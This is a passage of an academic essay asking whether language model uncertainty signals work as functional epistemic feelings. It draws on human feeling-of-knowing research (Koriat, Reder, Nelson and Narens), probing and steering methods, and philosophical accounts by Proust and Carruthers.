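# Whether Language Model Uncertainty Signals Are Functional Epistemic Feelings

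## Epistemic feelings, language models and the question

Epistemic feelings are feelings that people have about their own knowledge or thinking, such as the feeling that they know something, that they are certain, that an answer is right, or that a face is familiar. Psychologists and philosophers also call them noetic or metacognitive feelings. For example, someone who can't recall which actor played the detective in a film may still feel that the name is on the tip of their tongue and will come soon, so they keep trying instead of looking it up. The feeling of knowing is the sense, before recalling an answer, that it is in memory. *Epistemic feelings, epistemic emotions* (Arango-Muñoz and Michaelian, 2014) illustrates it with a television quiz in which contestants lose points if they press the buzzer and then fail to answer. Contestants often press it before the answer has come to mind,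 on a gut feeling that it will.

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can be in a position that looks similar. Suppose a user asks a model which month of 1887 a small village school opened in. The model assigns a probability of 31% to "March" as the next word, 27% to "April" and 22% to "May", and spreads the rest over the other months. It outputs "March". When the user asks how sure it is, the model outputs something like "I'm not certain, and it may have been April."

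The feeling about the actor's name changes what the person does next. The question is whether the spread over the months, or some other sign of uncertainty in the model, plays the same role by affecting whether the model answers, holds back or expresses doubt.

On one view, the model contains a state that carries information about whether it can answer. This state is available across different tasks, changes what the model does, and produces the sentence about not being certain. On the opposed view, the percentages are statistics of the output. An engineer can compute and use them, for instance to send doubtful questions to a search engine, but nothing inside the model uses them to assess what it knows. The model produces the sentence about uncertainty because it learned from text in which people write such sentences about obscure matters. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a review of the field by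 Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), reports that some researchers see a working form of self-monitoring in language models, while others see a by-product of patterns in the training data. Zakharova's *Missing the Subject* raises the same doubt about a chatbot that reports feeling uncertain. The chatbot may be describing a state of its own, or the report may be "merely sophisticated linguistic mimicry".

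The probability of the next word, the variety among answers when a user repeats a question, and the percentage a model gives when asked for its confidence are different quantities, so one could function as an epistemic feeling while the others do not. Showing that a signal is only a probability would not settle whether it does. The philosopher Peter Carruthers and others hold that even the human feeling of uncertainty comes solely from estimates of how likely things are, not from any assessment of one's own thinking. *Some Worries About the Probability Account of the Feelings of (Un)Certainty* disputes that account, arguing partly that people's feelings of certainty vary when their probability estimates do not. If Carruthers is right, though, a feeling and a statistic differ less than the two opposed views suggest.

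The question also sets consciousness aside. For Arango-Muñoz and Michaelian, a feeling is a conscious experience, so it has phenomenal character, meaning that there is something it is like to have it. A functional epistemic feeling is a state that plays the causal role of an epistemic feeling, whether or not anything consciously feels it, so a model could have one without any experience. Some researchers use "functional" more loosely. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply "functional feeling of knowing" to a model's judgment about whether it can answer a question, and they add that training a model to judge correctly does not validate any account of the human process. Playing a causal role requires more than a correct judgment, because the judgment must also affect something.

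### Monitoring and control

The usual vocabulary for that role comes from research on human memory. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) divide a thinking system into two levels. The object level does the ordinary work, such as searching memory for a name, and the meta-level keeps a model of how that work is going. In monitoring, information about the object level reaches the meta-level and updates this model. In control, the meta-level starts, continues or stops an activity at the object level.

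When a person can't recall a name, a quick first feeling of knowing starts the search. They keep searching while the feeling lasts, and give up or look the name up when it fades. A student preparing for an exam goes through a similar cycle, judging how well they have learned an item, comparing that with the level the exam will require, and studying until they reach it. Epistemic feelings belong to the monitoring half of this cycle. In *Metacognition*, Proust (2025) describes them as arising from the processing of the task itself and prompting a person to continue the task or drop it.

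Monitoring and control can occur separately. Nelson and Narens describe a mechanism that issues commands but gets no feedback, and a "spylike" one that has information about a system but no influence over it. The second matters most for language models, because a signal inside a model could track precisely which questions the model will get wrong without changing any of its answers. Such a signal would be monitoring at best, and it would fall short of what the feeling does for the person with the name on the tip of their tongue.

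An epistemic feeling can also be functional without being accurate. Nelson and Narens treat people as imperfect instruments for measuring their own minds, whose reports omit some of what is there and add things that are not. They compare studying introspection to examining a telescope to learn where it distorts, instead of trusting whatever it shows. A person can still act on a distorted reading, as when a student stops studying a chapter because she wrongly feels she has learned it. So a model whose confidence is often wrong could still have a functional epistemic feeling, provided that the confidence guides what it does, and a model with accurate confidence scores could lack one.

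### How a language model produces text

In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as a system that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. A chatbot produces everything it writes by repeating this operation.

The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It mostly keeps common English words whole but splits words in other languages more. Jurafsky and Martin, for example, count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. The model then looks up each token's vector, a long list of numbers, in a table and combines it with information about the token's place in the text.

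These vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other tokens. The feed-forward part works on each token's vector separately. Both add their results to the vector instead of replacing it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for finding and changing what models compute, write the update in a form that comes to this, once a rescaling step is left out:

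x′ = x + A(x) + F(x + A(x))

Here x is the vector that enters the layer, A is the output of attention, F is the output of the feed-forward part, and x′ is the vector passed to the next layer. The vector at a given layer and token is an activation. Researchers examine activations to learn what information a model has at a given point in a text.

At each token, attention uses only the vectors of that token and the tokens before it, so later text cannot change what the model computed at an earlier token. The appendix of *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) gives this rule in full.

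After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a score for every token in its vocabulary. As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains, the softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities, which are all positive and add up to one. The software either takes the most probable token or samples one, drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, the text "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 44%, "the" 33%, "your" 15% and "that" 8%. If the software draws "all", it adds the word to the text and runs the model again, and "the" now gets 77%. The model answers questions in the same way. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is a probable next token, and "Darwin" is probable after "Charles".

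A model therefore produces a spread of probability at every token, whether or not there is anything to be uncertain about. After "So long and thanks for", the spread has little to do with ignorance, because several words would fit. *On the attribution of confidence* (2024), a philosophical paper on whether language models have degrees of belief, describes each probability as an estimate of how likely a token is to come next. This is different from how likely a claim is to be true. The two are close in the village school example, since each month is a different answer, but not in most running text.

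The spread also affects behaviour automatically. If a user asks about the school ten times and the software samples each time, the answers will vary, and they will vary more if the distribution is flatter. This is hardly control in Nelson and Narens's sense, because a die also gives varied results without assessing anything.

The backward-looking design raises a harder problem about the sentence in which the model expresses doubt. When the software picks "March", it adds the word to the text but not the 31%, so the model cannot look up that figure when it later generates "not certain". The conversation also doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a prompt changes only the context and the activations. So any difference between a question the model can answer and one it cannot must reach the later sentence through the text or the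 activations.

That can happen in several ways. Attention gives the later tokens access to activations from just before "March" appeared, which may hold much of the information that produced the 31%. The model can also evaluate the question and its answer afresh, much as it would if somebody else had written the answer. Or the hedge may depend on the topic alone. Jurafsky and Martin observe that answers are probable continuations of questions because the training text contains so many answers that follow questions. By the same reasoning, an expression of doubt is a probable continuation of a question about the opening of a village school in 1887. The wording could be identical in every case, so someone who reads only the chat cannot tell which of these produced it.

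### Probes, steering and two ways to score confidence

Researchers can estimate a model's uncertainty by computing a score from its output probabilities, asking it for its confidence in words or numbers, or training a probe, which is a simple classifier or regression that reads information from the model's activations. To build a probe, they might run the model on a thousand questions, save the activation at one layer for each, mark whether the model answered correctly, and fit a weighted sum of the activation's numbers that predicts the mark. If the probe also works on new questions, the activations contain information about whether the answer will be right. But the researchers trained the probe to find this information, and the model itself may not use it. A successful probe therefore doesn't establish that the model monitors itself in Nelson and Narens's sense.

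Steering is the corresponding test of influence. Researchers add a multiple of a chosen vector v to an activation h while the model is running, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength of the change. The vector might be the average activation on questions the model answers correctly minus the average on questions it gets wrong. If adding v makes the model attempt questions it would otherwise decline, and subtracting v makes it decline questions it would otherwise attempt, then that direction in the activations has some influence on the decision. A large enough change in almost any direction will disturb a model, so the effect means little until researchers compare it with that of a random vector of the same length.

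Calibration and AUROC both measure how well confidence scores fit the facts, and they are easy to confuse. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of correct answers. For example, someone who reports 75% confidence on a series of questions is well calibrated if 75% of those answers are correct (Steyvers and Peters, 2025, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*). AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking: the probability that a random correct answer has a higher confidence score than a random incorrect one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

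Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets six right, and gives every answer a confidence of 60%. Its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5, because all 24 pairings of a right answer with a wrong one have tied scores, and a tie counts as half. The score can't help a user decide which four answers to check. If the model instead gives 40% to each right answer and 30% to each wrong one, the AUROC rises to 1, but the calibration is poor because the answers marked 40% are right every time.

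Both measures compare a score with the correctness of the answers, so they assess monitoring but not control. In the second case, the score perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, but the model still answered all ten questions, including the four it could have declined.

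## What epistemic feelings do in people

Someone taking a test can leave blank the questions they feel unsure about. Psychologists have studied what causes such feelings and what effects they have, and most of their experiments concern the feeling of knowing.

### The idea of a memory monitor

The psychologist J. T. Hart introduced the usual procedure for studying the feeling of knowing in 1965. An experimenter asks for a one-word answer, such as the capital of Finland. Participants who can't recall it judge whether they would recognise it, and then try to pick it out from several alternatives. Hart found that they succeeded more often when they had felt they knew the answer. Later experiments confirmed this, although the correlations are usually moderate.

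Hart proposed that people have an internal monitor with direct access to memory, which detects whether an answer is there even when they can't retrieve it. Such a monitor would save them from searching for things they never learned. Asher Koriat, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, compares it to the directory of a computer disk, which lists the file names so that the computer can report a missing file without searching the whole disk. If people have such a monitor, the feeling of knowing is accurate because the monitor detects the stored answer itself, and it should still do so when the wrong things come to mind.

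*Our knowledge of our own knowledge* (Koriat, 1995) describes an episode that makes Hart's view harder to believe. At a conference, Koriat was trying to recall who wrote a book on thinking, and could produce only the letters W and N and, less confidently, S. After a day of this, a friend suggested Wason. Koriat saw at once that Wason was the wrong author but that the letters had come from that name, put them aside, and within minutes recalled the right one, McKellar. If Hart was right, the feeling of knowing came from the stored name McKellar all along, while the letters came from Wason. Koriat thinks the letters helped produce the feeling.

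### Familiar questions

In 1987, the psychologist Lynne Reder proposed an alternative to Hart's monitor, the cue-familiarity account. On this account, a question that seems familiar produces a quick feeling of knowing before any search for the answer. In her experiments, participants judged how common various words were, then saw general-knowledge questions that contained some of those words. The earlier exposure made them more likely to feel that they could answer, but they did not recall or recognise more answers.

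*What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing* (Reder and Ritter, 1992) found that familiarity with parts of an arithmetic problem can make people feel they know the answer. Participants had to decide quickly whether they knew the answer to a problem or would need to work it out. Those who had repeatedly seen 25 + 39 were more likely to choose "know" for 25 + 46 or 25 × 39, which they had never seen.

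A stricter test varies the familiarity of the question and the strength of the answer separately. Schwartz and Metcalfe did this in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, using pairs of words in which the first was the cue for recalling the second. Participants either read the second word or generated it themselves, which usually makes a word easier to remember. They had rated half of the cue words for pleasantness beforehand, which made those cues more familiar. Generating the answers improved recall but did not change the feeling of knowing, while familiar cues strengthened the feeling but did not change recall. If the feeling came from detecting stored answers, it should have increased with generation and not with cue familiarity. Exposure to the answer did strengthen the feeling in one of their experiments, but it generally has no effect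 on it.

Unfamiliarity also affects people's judgments about what they know. Someone asked "What is the phone number of Woody Allen's parents?" can immediately say they don't know. When experimenters make the wording of an unanswerable question more familiar, people take longer to say that they don't know, and more often wrongly claim that they do.

### Fragments that come to mind

In *How Do We Know That We Know*, Koriat (1993) proposed the accessibility model of the feeling of knowing. When people search for an answer, fragments of it come to mind, along with associations and related facts. According to the model, the feeling depends on how much comes to mind and how easily, whether or not it is correct.

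To test the model, Koriat needed material that nobody already knew. Thirty students saw 40 strings of four consonants, such as FKDR, for one second each. After each string, they named the colours of words on a screen for 18 seconds, then reported as many of the string's letters as they could. Each correct letter earned a point, but a wrong letter cancelled the points for that string, so the students had a reason to report only letters they believed were correct. They then rated their chance, from 0 to 100, of picking the string out of eight, and tried to pick it.

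The more correct letters students reported, the higher they rated their chances of recognizing the string, but wrong letters raised the ratings too. When Koriat compared cases with the same number of correct letters, those with more wrong letters had higher ratings in 19 of 20 comparisons, even though recognition was lower in 15 of 19. In two cases, a student reported four letters that were all wrong, and the average rating was 90. Both students had recalled the previous string perfectly and now had a vivid, complete memory of the wrong letters.

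The feeling can be accurate even if wrong fragments count as much as right ones. Koriat's explanation is that most of what comes to mind is correct, as were about 90% of the letters in this experiment. The amount that comes to mind is therefore a good guide to whether the answer is in memory, even for someone who can't tell which fragments are right.

Koriat checked this with the gamma correlation, which is common in research on memory. Take every pair of strings in which a student recognised one and missed the other. If C is the number of pairs in which the recognised string had the higher rating, and D the number in which it had the lower, then

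G = (C − D) / (C + D)

Gamma runs from −1 to 1, and when no ratings tie it equals twice the AUROC minus one. It averaged 0.55 between the feeling of knowing and recognition, and was 0.58 between the number of letters reported and recognition. An observer who only counted the reported letters could therefore predict recognition as well as the students could from their own feelings, which is hard to explain if the students also had a monitor with direct access to the string.

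If this explanation is right, the feeling of knowing should stop being accurate when most of what comes to mind is wrong. "What is the capital of Australia?" is a deceptive question of this kind, because it brings Sydney to mind more often than Canberra. *Illusions of Knowing* (Koriat, 1998) reports two experiments that included many such questions. On ordinary questions, the correlation between the feeling and later recognition of the answer was 0.50 in the first experiment and 0.31 in the second. On deceptive questions it was −0.05 and −0.18, so in the second experiment a stronger feeling went with a lower chance of recognising the answer. For the deceptive questions that produced the strongest feelings, participants gave themselves about a 90% chance of choosing the right answer out of four, but they chose it about 35% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

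These illusions depend partly on the question. Koriat and Lieblich (1977) gave 56 people 62 definitions and asked for the word that each defined. When they split the participants into two groups, the definitions that often left people in one group with a word on the tip of the tongue tended to do the same in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. How strongly a definition made people feel they knew the word was unrelated to how well it elicited the word.

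### How familiarity and fragments combine

Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, argued that both accounts are right and that the two cues work in sequence. People search their memory when a question is familiar, and whatever they retrieve then strengthens the feeling. They search little when the question is unfamiliar, so they retrieve few fragments.

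One experiment used sets of four questions that independently varied how familiar the topic was and how many possible answers came to mind. One set asked who composed and who choreographed the ballet *Swan Lake*, and the same two questions about *The Legend of Joseph*. *Swan Lake* is the more familiar ballet, and people can think of more composers than choreographers. Each of 40 students answered half of the 72 questions and rated their chance of choosing the right answer from four options, on a scale from 25% (guessing) to 100%.

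The students' average confidence rating was 49.2% for questions about familiar things and 33.0% for questions about unfamiliar ones. Ratings were also higher when the answer came from a large category than from a small one (44.6% against 37.6%), even though having more candidates should, if anything, make the right one harder to find. As predicted, category size mattered mainly for familiar questions. This confidence was not justified, since the students chose correctly 27.6% of the time and did no better on familiar questions overall.

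Koriat and Levy-Sadot found the same pattern when they looked separately at eight sets of questions to which nobody had recalled a correct answer. They did this because the students had recalled slightly more correct answers to the familiar questions, so a defender of Hart's monitor could argue that the students may have detected answers that were in memory.

Their explanation also fits an earlier finding about Yale University. When researchers asked Israeli participants which US state it is in, nobody gave the right answer, and 42% gave a wrong one, naming nine different states between them. Those who gave no answer thought they had a 45% chance of recognising the right answer, but only 8% did. Nobody answered the same question about the College of William and Mary, an unfamiliar name, and participants appropriately felt that they didn't know. Both questions have the same 50 possible answers,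 but only the familiar name led people to start considering them.

Koriat and Levy-Sadot's experiments provide stronger evidence that familiarity and fragments are separate cues than that familiarity acts first. The researchers asked some participants to respond as soon as they had read a question and others to wait ten seconds. If familiarity acts first, only familiarity should have affected the quick responses, which took 2.2 seconds on average, but category size affected them too. The predicted difference between quick and delayed responses was not statistically significant.

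### Searching, answering and withholding

People spend longer searching for an answer when they have a strong feeling of knowing it, and longer still before giving up on a word that is on the tip of their tongue. The feeling may keep them searching, but Koriat points out in *Are We Frightened Because We Run Away* that most of the evidence for this is correlational. Behaviour can also influence feeling. Students who choose how long to study each item feel less confident about the items that took them longest, apparently because they take their effort as a sign that an item is hard. In memory searches, a question that brings a lot to mind could both prolong the search and strengthen the feeling of knowing, without either causing the other.

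Experiments that change the feeling are more informative. Reder found that when irrelevant exposure to a question's terms misled people about what they knew, they also chose the wrong strategy, such as trying to retrieve an answer they would have done better to work out. In Koriat and Levy-Sadot's experiment on timing, participants decided whether each question would count towards a bonus, gaining a point if they got it right and losing one if they got it wrong. After ten seconds' thought, they bet on 69.5% of the familiar questions and 27.9% of the unfamiliar ones. Overall they got 44.9% right with two options to choose from, so the typical bet lost. However, the bets were also the measure of the feeling of knowing, so the experiment could not separate the feeling from the choice.

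*Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) measured confidence in an answer separately from the decision to report it. Koriat and Goldsmith wanted to know how a witness sworn to tell the truth decides which memories to report. In one phase, students had to answer every general-knowledge question and rate their confidence in each answer. In another, they could leave questions unanswered, under a payment scheme that rewarded accuracy. The gamma correlation between a student's confidence in an answer and the decision to report it was 0.93 when students chose among options and 0.97 when they recalled the answer themselves.

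Koriat and Goldsmith also found that people relied heavily on confidence to decide what to report even when the questions were ones on which confidence was a poor guide to correctness. This counts against the possibility that the students had some other way of telling which answers were right, and that both their confidence and their choices reflected it. Koriat (2000) concludes in *The Feeling of Knowing* that people are "blind followers" of their metacognitive judgments.

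How much people gain by withholding uncertain answers depends on how well their feeling of certainty tracks the truth. Suppose a witness has ten possible answers in mind, six of them right, and withholds the four that feel least certain. If those four are the wrong ones, everything the witness says is accurate and no correct answer is lost. If the feeling is unrelated to the truth, about 60% of what the witness says will still be right, but the court will hear fewer facts. Koriat and Goldsmith found that the gain in accuracy and the loss in quantity depended on both how well people could monitor their answers and how strong their incentive was to be accurate.

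People who doubt an answer can withhold it or make it less precise. A witness who is unsure that a car passed at 2:10 can say that it passed in the early afternoon. Goldsmith and Koriat (1999) call this control over the "grain size" of a report, and their first results suggested that people use it strategically, giving up precision to be right. In conversation, a vaguer statement also conveys some of the speaker's uncertainty to the listener.

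The same feeling can lead to opposite choices when a person's goal changes. Students who want to learn a whole list go back to the items they feel least sure of, but students who need to remember only a few items choose the ones they feel surest of. People combine the feeling with what they want and what they stand to lose, so it doesn't trigger a fixed response the way bright light makes the pupil contract.

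### Feelings and deliberate judgments

People can estimate what they know by reasoning or from a feeling. A student who has to answer 8 of 12 exam questions may choose by reasoning about how long she studied each topic and how recently she reviewed it. Or she may stay with a question because she feels that the name it asks for is about to come to her. Koriat calls the reasoned estimate an information-based judgment and the felt one an experience-based judgment, and illustrates them with the phrases "I ought to know the answer" and "I feel that I know the answer".

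A feeling of knowing differs from the student's estimate of how well she knows a topic, even though the experiments on cues treat the feeling as an inference too. The student can state the reasons for her estimate, and she can revise it if she remembers that she skipped a chapter. The processes that produce a feeling of knowing are automatic. People don't think "many letters came to mind, so I probably know this", and the experience seems more like sensing the missing word directly, which may be why Hart's monitor was such a natural idea.

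Not knowing where a feeling came from also makes it hard to correct. When Jacoby and Whitehouse showed people a word just before a memory test, those who didn't notice it had the illusion of remembering, while those who noticed it became less inclined to say they remembered. People can rarely correct a feeling of knowing in this way, because they can't tell whether a fragment belongs to the answer until they have the answer. Koriat could trace the W and the N to Wason only after the friend had suggested the name.

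A confidence rating of 70% could come from a feeling or from a judgment, and the rating alone doesn't show which. Koriat's meaningless letter strings reduce this problem, because general knowledge gives people no reason to think they should know FKDR. Philosophers disagree about some other cases. In *The Phenomenology of Remembering Is an Epistemic Feeling*, Perrin, Michaelian and Sant'Anna (2020) argue that the sense that a remembered event lies in one's own past is a feeling produced by monitoring the process of remembering. On a rival view, it is a judgment about what the memory contains.

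### Before and after an answer

The feeling of knowing concerns what a person could produce, while certainty concerns something they have already produced. Arango-Muñoz and Michaelian, who take this distinction from Proust's work, connect each feeling with a different decision. Before trying to remember something, a person has to decide whether to rely on memory or use another source, such as a notebook, and a feeling of knowing helps them choose. Once an answer has come to mind, feelings of certainty, rightness or error help them decide whether to accept it, as when someone finishes a sum and senses a mistake.

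A person can feel that she knows an answer without feeling that the answer she comes up with is right. For example, she may feel sure that she knows a colleague's name and then doubt the name that comes to mind. Similarly, a system might predict well which questions it can answer but be unable to detect whether a particular answer is right.

Certainty also seems to come from cues. In another of Koriat's experiments, 100 English speakers matched pairs of opposites such as "light" and "heavy" with their equivalents in languages they didn't know, and rated their confidence in each match. Koriat chose many pairs for which the wrong match sounds more natural. On pairs that most people matched correctly, confidence tracked accuracy well, and answers with the highest rating were right 85% of the time. On pairs that most people got wrong, participants were more confident in their wrong answers than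 in their right ones. Their certainty depended on how natural a match sounded, which is usually, but not always, a sign that the match is correct.

Experiments can mix the two feelings in a single rating. Koriat and Levy-Sadot asked students to rate their chance of recognising the answer whether or not they had written one down. The average rating was 77.5% after a written answer and 36.8% after a blank, although only a quarter of the written answers were correct. The rating concerns what the student might still recognise after leaving a blank, but it must partly express certainty about the answer if the student has written one.

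### The role in outline

An epistemic feeling arises automatically from cues such as familiarity, the amount that comes to mind and the ease with which it comes. People have little control over which cues contribute, and they usually can't tell which ones produced the feeling. The feeling also comes in degrees. When Koriat sorted the ratings from the letter experiment into ten bands, from lowest to highest, the share of strings that students recognised rose with the ratings, with a correlation of 0.97. That would be surprising if the ratings came from a monitor that detected only whether a string was in memory.

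Epistemic feelings can change how long a person searches their memory, whether they answer, and how precisely they report what they remember. The effect also depends on the person's goals, so someone who would withhold a date they were unsure of in court might offer it in a pub quiz.

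## What a state must have to count as an epistemic feeling

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what human epistemic feelings require. Four objections to the claim that language models could have such feelings, even in the functional sense, each assume a disputed requirement, and none relies on experiments. The objections are that models may feel nothing, that their probabilities concern words whereas a feeling of knowing concerns one's own memory, that they have no bodies, and that perhaps nothing is pleasant or unpleasant for them.

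### Whether it must be felt

The case for requiring consciousness comes from what a feeling allows people to do. Koriat distinguishes automatic behaviour, in which influences outside a person's awareness lead straight to action, from controlled behaviour, such as when someone remembers that she has to call the doctor and picks up the phone. The Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède saw automatic behaviour in an amnesic patient he had pricked with a pin. She later refused to shake his hand, although she could not remember the pinprick.

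In Koriat's view, the feeling of knowing connects automatic processes with conscious control. The cues behind the feeling work automatically, but the feeling is conscious and sums them up, so a person can weigh it against her goals and decide whether to act on it. If epistemic feelings let people choose how to use information that would otherwise affect them automatically, and only a conscious state can give them that choice, then a state that nobody feels can't play this role.

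Psychologists already disagreed about whether metacognition is explicit or implicit, and Koriat (1998) quotes some of their conflicting opinions. Funnell, Metcalfe and Tsapkini described judging what one knows as "a classic, almost definitional, explicit task". Kelley and Jacoby had come to think that metacognition and implicit memory, which works without awareness, were too similar to be separate topics.

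Spehn and Reder (2000), in *The Unconscious Feeling of Knowing*, deny that control needs a conscious state. They ask why the output of monitoring could not be unconscious and still guide an unconscious control process. Someone who sees 17 × 13 decides in under a second whether to recall the answer or work it out, usually without noticing any feeling. In their view, people become aware of this early assessment only when it stays strong while the search keeps failing, which is the tip-of-the-tongue state.

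Their main evidence is an experiment Reder published in 1987. Participants read stories and judged whether statements about them were plausible. They could search their memory for the statement itself or reason from the rest of the story. For one group, 80% of the plausible statements had appeared in the story, and for the other only 20% had. Response times showed that the groups came to rely on direct recall to different degrees. In the last four stories, Reder set the proportion at 50% for everyone, and the two groups' response times became very similar. The participants had adjusted their strategy to how well it worked, but they reported no awareness of the strategy, the proportion or the change.

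Asking people what they noticed is a fairly weak test of what they were aware of at the time. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that evidence for unconscious influence is only as good as the measure of awareness, although they think such influence is likely anyway. Spehn and Reder consider whether participants were briefly aware of the changes and then forgot them, but they doubt that an experience so fleeting that everyone forgot it was awareness at all.

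In reply, Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2000), in *Conscious and Unconscious Metacognition*, agree that unconscious processes can change a person's strategy, and they leave open whether people monitor their own knowledge unconsciously. They would call this "unconscious monitoring" rather than an unconscious feeling, because they take feelings to be conscious by nature. They also doubt that Reder's results require any hidden assessment. In a well-known experiment, students who had worked with words about old age walked more slowly down a corridor afterwards, though other researchers later failed to reproduce the effect. Such an effect would not require the students to have formed a new belief, and Reder's participants may not have formed one either. For Koriat and Levy-Sadot, the most important difference is that an automatic influence prescribes one course of action, while a feeling leaves a person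 some room not to act on it.

Part of this disagreement is about words, as in a parallel dispute about emotions. *Conscious experience and emotion* (Marchetti, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants saw happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly to notice them, then tasted a fruit drink. Those who had seen happy faces rated the drink as more pleasant and drank more of it, but reported feeling no different from the others. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux holds that there are no unconscious emotions, so he could not call the faces' effect an emotion. The philosopher Jesse Prinz would call it an emotion, and says that emotions are feelings only when they are conscious. Both could accept every detail of the experiment. Defining a functional epistemic feeling by its causal role is the same kind of choice as Prinz's.

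The rest of the disagreement depends on what "conscious" means. The philosopher Ned Block distinguished two senses in 1995. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, and access conscious if its content is available for reasoning and for the deliberate control of action and speech. Koriat's evidence, such as the students who restudied different items when their goal changed, is about access. It shows that the students could combine information about their own memory with their goals, but not that their experience was responsible for this.

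A defender of Koriat could reply that the two senses go together in people, so information about memory becomes available only by being felt. That may be true of human brains, but another kind of system might make information available differently. The two senses may not even go together reliably in people. Fernández Velasco and Loev (2024), in *Metacognitive Feelings*, hold that an epistemic feeling can affect experience from the fringe of awareness without being directly accessible.

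So a functional epistemic feeling need not be felt. Koriat's argument does, however, support requiring the state to leave room for other considerations instead of forcing one response.

### Whether it must be about one's own mind

Suppose someone locks the door to leave on holiday and suddenly feels unsure whether she turned off the stove. *Some Worries About the Probability Account of the Feelings of (Un)Certainty* uses this example to set out an account on which she has assessed her own belief about the stove and found too little reason for it. To do that, she must represent the belief as a belief. If all epistemic feelings work this way, a system without concepts such as belief and memory can't have any. The model's probability distribution over the months of 1887 would not qualify, because it is about months rather than about a belief.

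Research on animals makes this requirement hard to defend. In a 2003 experiment, Smith, Shields and Washburn showed people and rhesus monkeys patterns of dots on a screen. Participants could classify each pattern as dense or sparse, or press a star to skip to the next one. A correct classification earned a reward, and a wrong one led to a delay. Both species pressed the star more often as the patterns approached the boundary between dense and sparse. The people said afterwards that they had pressed it when they felt uncertain. If the monkeys were uncertain in the same way, and if monkeys have no concept of belief, then uncertainty doesn't require that concept.

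Proust, in *The Representational Structure of Feelings*, accepts that the monkeys' uncertainty is metacognitive and drops the demand for concepts. On her view, often called evaluativism, a feeling is the output of a comparator, a mechanism that compares how something is going with how it was expected to go. When a person searches for a name, the comparator responds to features of the process, such as how quickly activity begins and how long it takes to settle. It has no access to the name or to anything else stored in memory. Proust uses this account to explain the role of cues such as familiarity and ease.

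Proust describes the content of a feeling as a set of values instead of a sentence. The set specifies an opportunity, when it is available, whether it is good or bad, how intense it is on a scale from 0 to 1, and how strongly it moves the person towards some action. When a name is on the tip of the tongue, the set might specify an opportunity to remember that is available soon, good, and 0.8 in intensity, with a strong push to keep searching. The words "I feel that I know this" contain the concept of knowledge, but they translate the feeling into another format and may add to it or alter it. Shea likewise describes a "procedural" metacognition that affects a mental process without the thinker needing any concept of that process.

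Evaluativism claims that epistemic feelings work without concepts and that they come from a distinct, primitive mechanism with its own inputs. A critic can accept one claim without the other. The evidence about cues doesn't establish a distinct mechanism, because ordinary inference could use the same cues. Even without such a mechanism, the feelings could still be a nonconceptual form of metacognition. Failing to find a separate monitoring component in a language model therefore would not show that the model lacks a functional epistemic feeling.

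Carruthers draws the opposite conclusion from the monkey experiments. He still requires metacognition to represent mental states, so he concludes that the feeling of uncertainty is not metacognitive. He defines it as the affective state that arises "when one appraises an action as unlikely to succeed". A monkey that has little confidence that a pattern is dense expects to gain little by pressing "dense", feels bad about that option, and presses the star. It represents only the pattern, the buttons and the likely results. Carruthers also believes that people learn about their own minds with the capacities they use to interpret other people. In the online discussion *How does metacognition work?*, Proust calls this strongly incompatible with her view.

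Carruthers adds that the feeling depends on the stakes and on a person's tolerance for risk. One way to make this precise is with a threshold that depends on both. Let *p* be the probability a person gives to some claim and *t* the probability she needs before she can stop worrying. She feels certain when *p* ≥ *t* and uncertain when *p* < *t*. Suppose she puts the chance that the stove is off at 97%. With that same estimate, she may feel fine on her way to the corner shop, where *t* is 95%, and uneasy before a two-week holiday, where *t* is 99%.

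*Some Worries About the Probability Account* objects that even a moving threshold leaves out what makes the feeling epistemic. The person at the door wants to know whether she is justified in treating the matter as settled, and good odds don't always settle it. Someone holding one of a thousand raffle tickets may put her chance of losing at 99.9% and still not feel certain before the draw that she will lose. Carruthers could say that her threshold is very high in this case, but then the threshold seems to depend on what kind of evidence she has, and the account was supposed to work without any assessment of the kind of evidence.

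If Carruthers is right, human uncertainty is about the world, so a model's signal can't be excluded for being about the world too. If Proust is right, a signal can evaluate a process without describing it, and whether a model has such a signal depends on how the signal arises and what it affects. The strict requirement for concepts of belief and memory would exclude the monkeys as well as the models, and it might also exclude most of what adults feel when they search for a name.

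Next-token probability doesn't easily qualify as an epistemic feeling even under Carruthers's account, the least demanding of these, which requires an appraisal of whether an action will succeed. When a model spreads probability over several words after "So long and thanks for", the spread doesn't indicate that choosing any of the likely ones would be a mistake.

### Whether it must be pleasant, unpleasant or bodily

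Fernández Velasco and Loev hold that epistemic feelings are affective, meaning that they have valence, or feel good or bad. Valence makes these feelings useful because it evaluates how the thinking is going and moves a person to continue or stop. If valence has this role and comes from the body, a system with no body lacks the part of the feeling that makes it useful.

Some of the evidence comes from facial muscles. When people read three words with a hidden connection, such as "salt", "deep" and "foam", which all suggest the sea, the muscle used in smiling becomes more active and the one used in frowning relaxes. This doesn't happen with unconnected words such as "dream", "ball" and "book". Other experiments interfere with the body directly. In one, a seat vibration too weak to notice accompanied some of the items in a recognition test and made people more likely to say they had seen those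 items before, whether or not they had. In another, disgusting images that participants did not consciously see changed how confident they were in judging the direction of movement on a screen.

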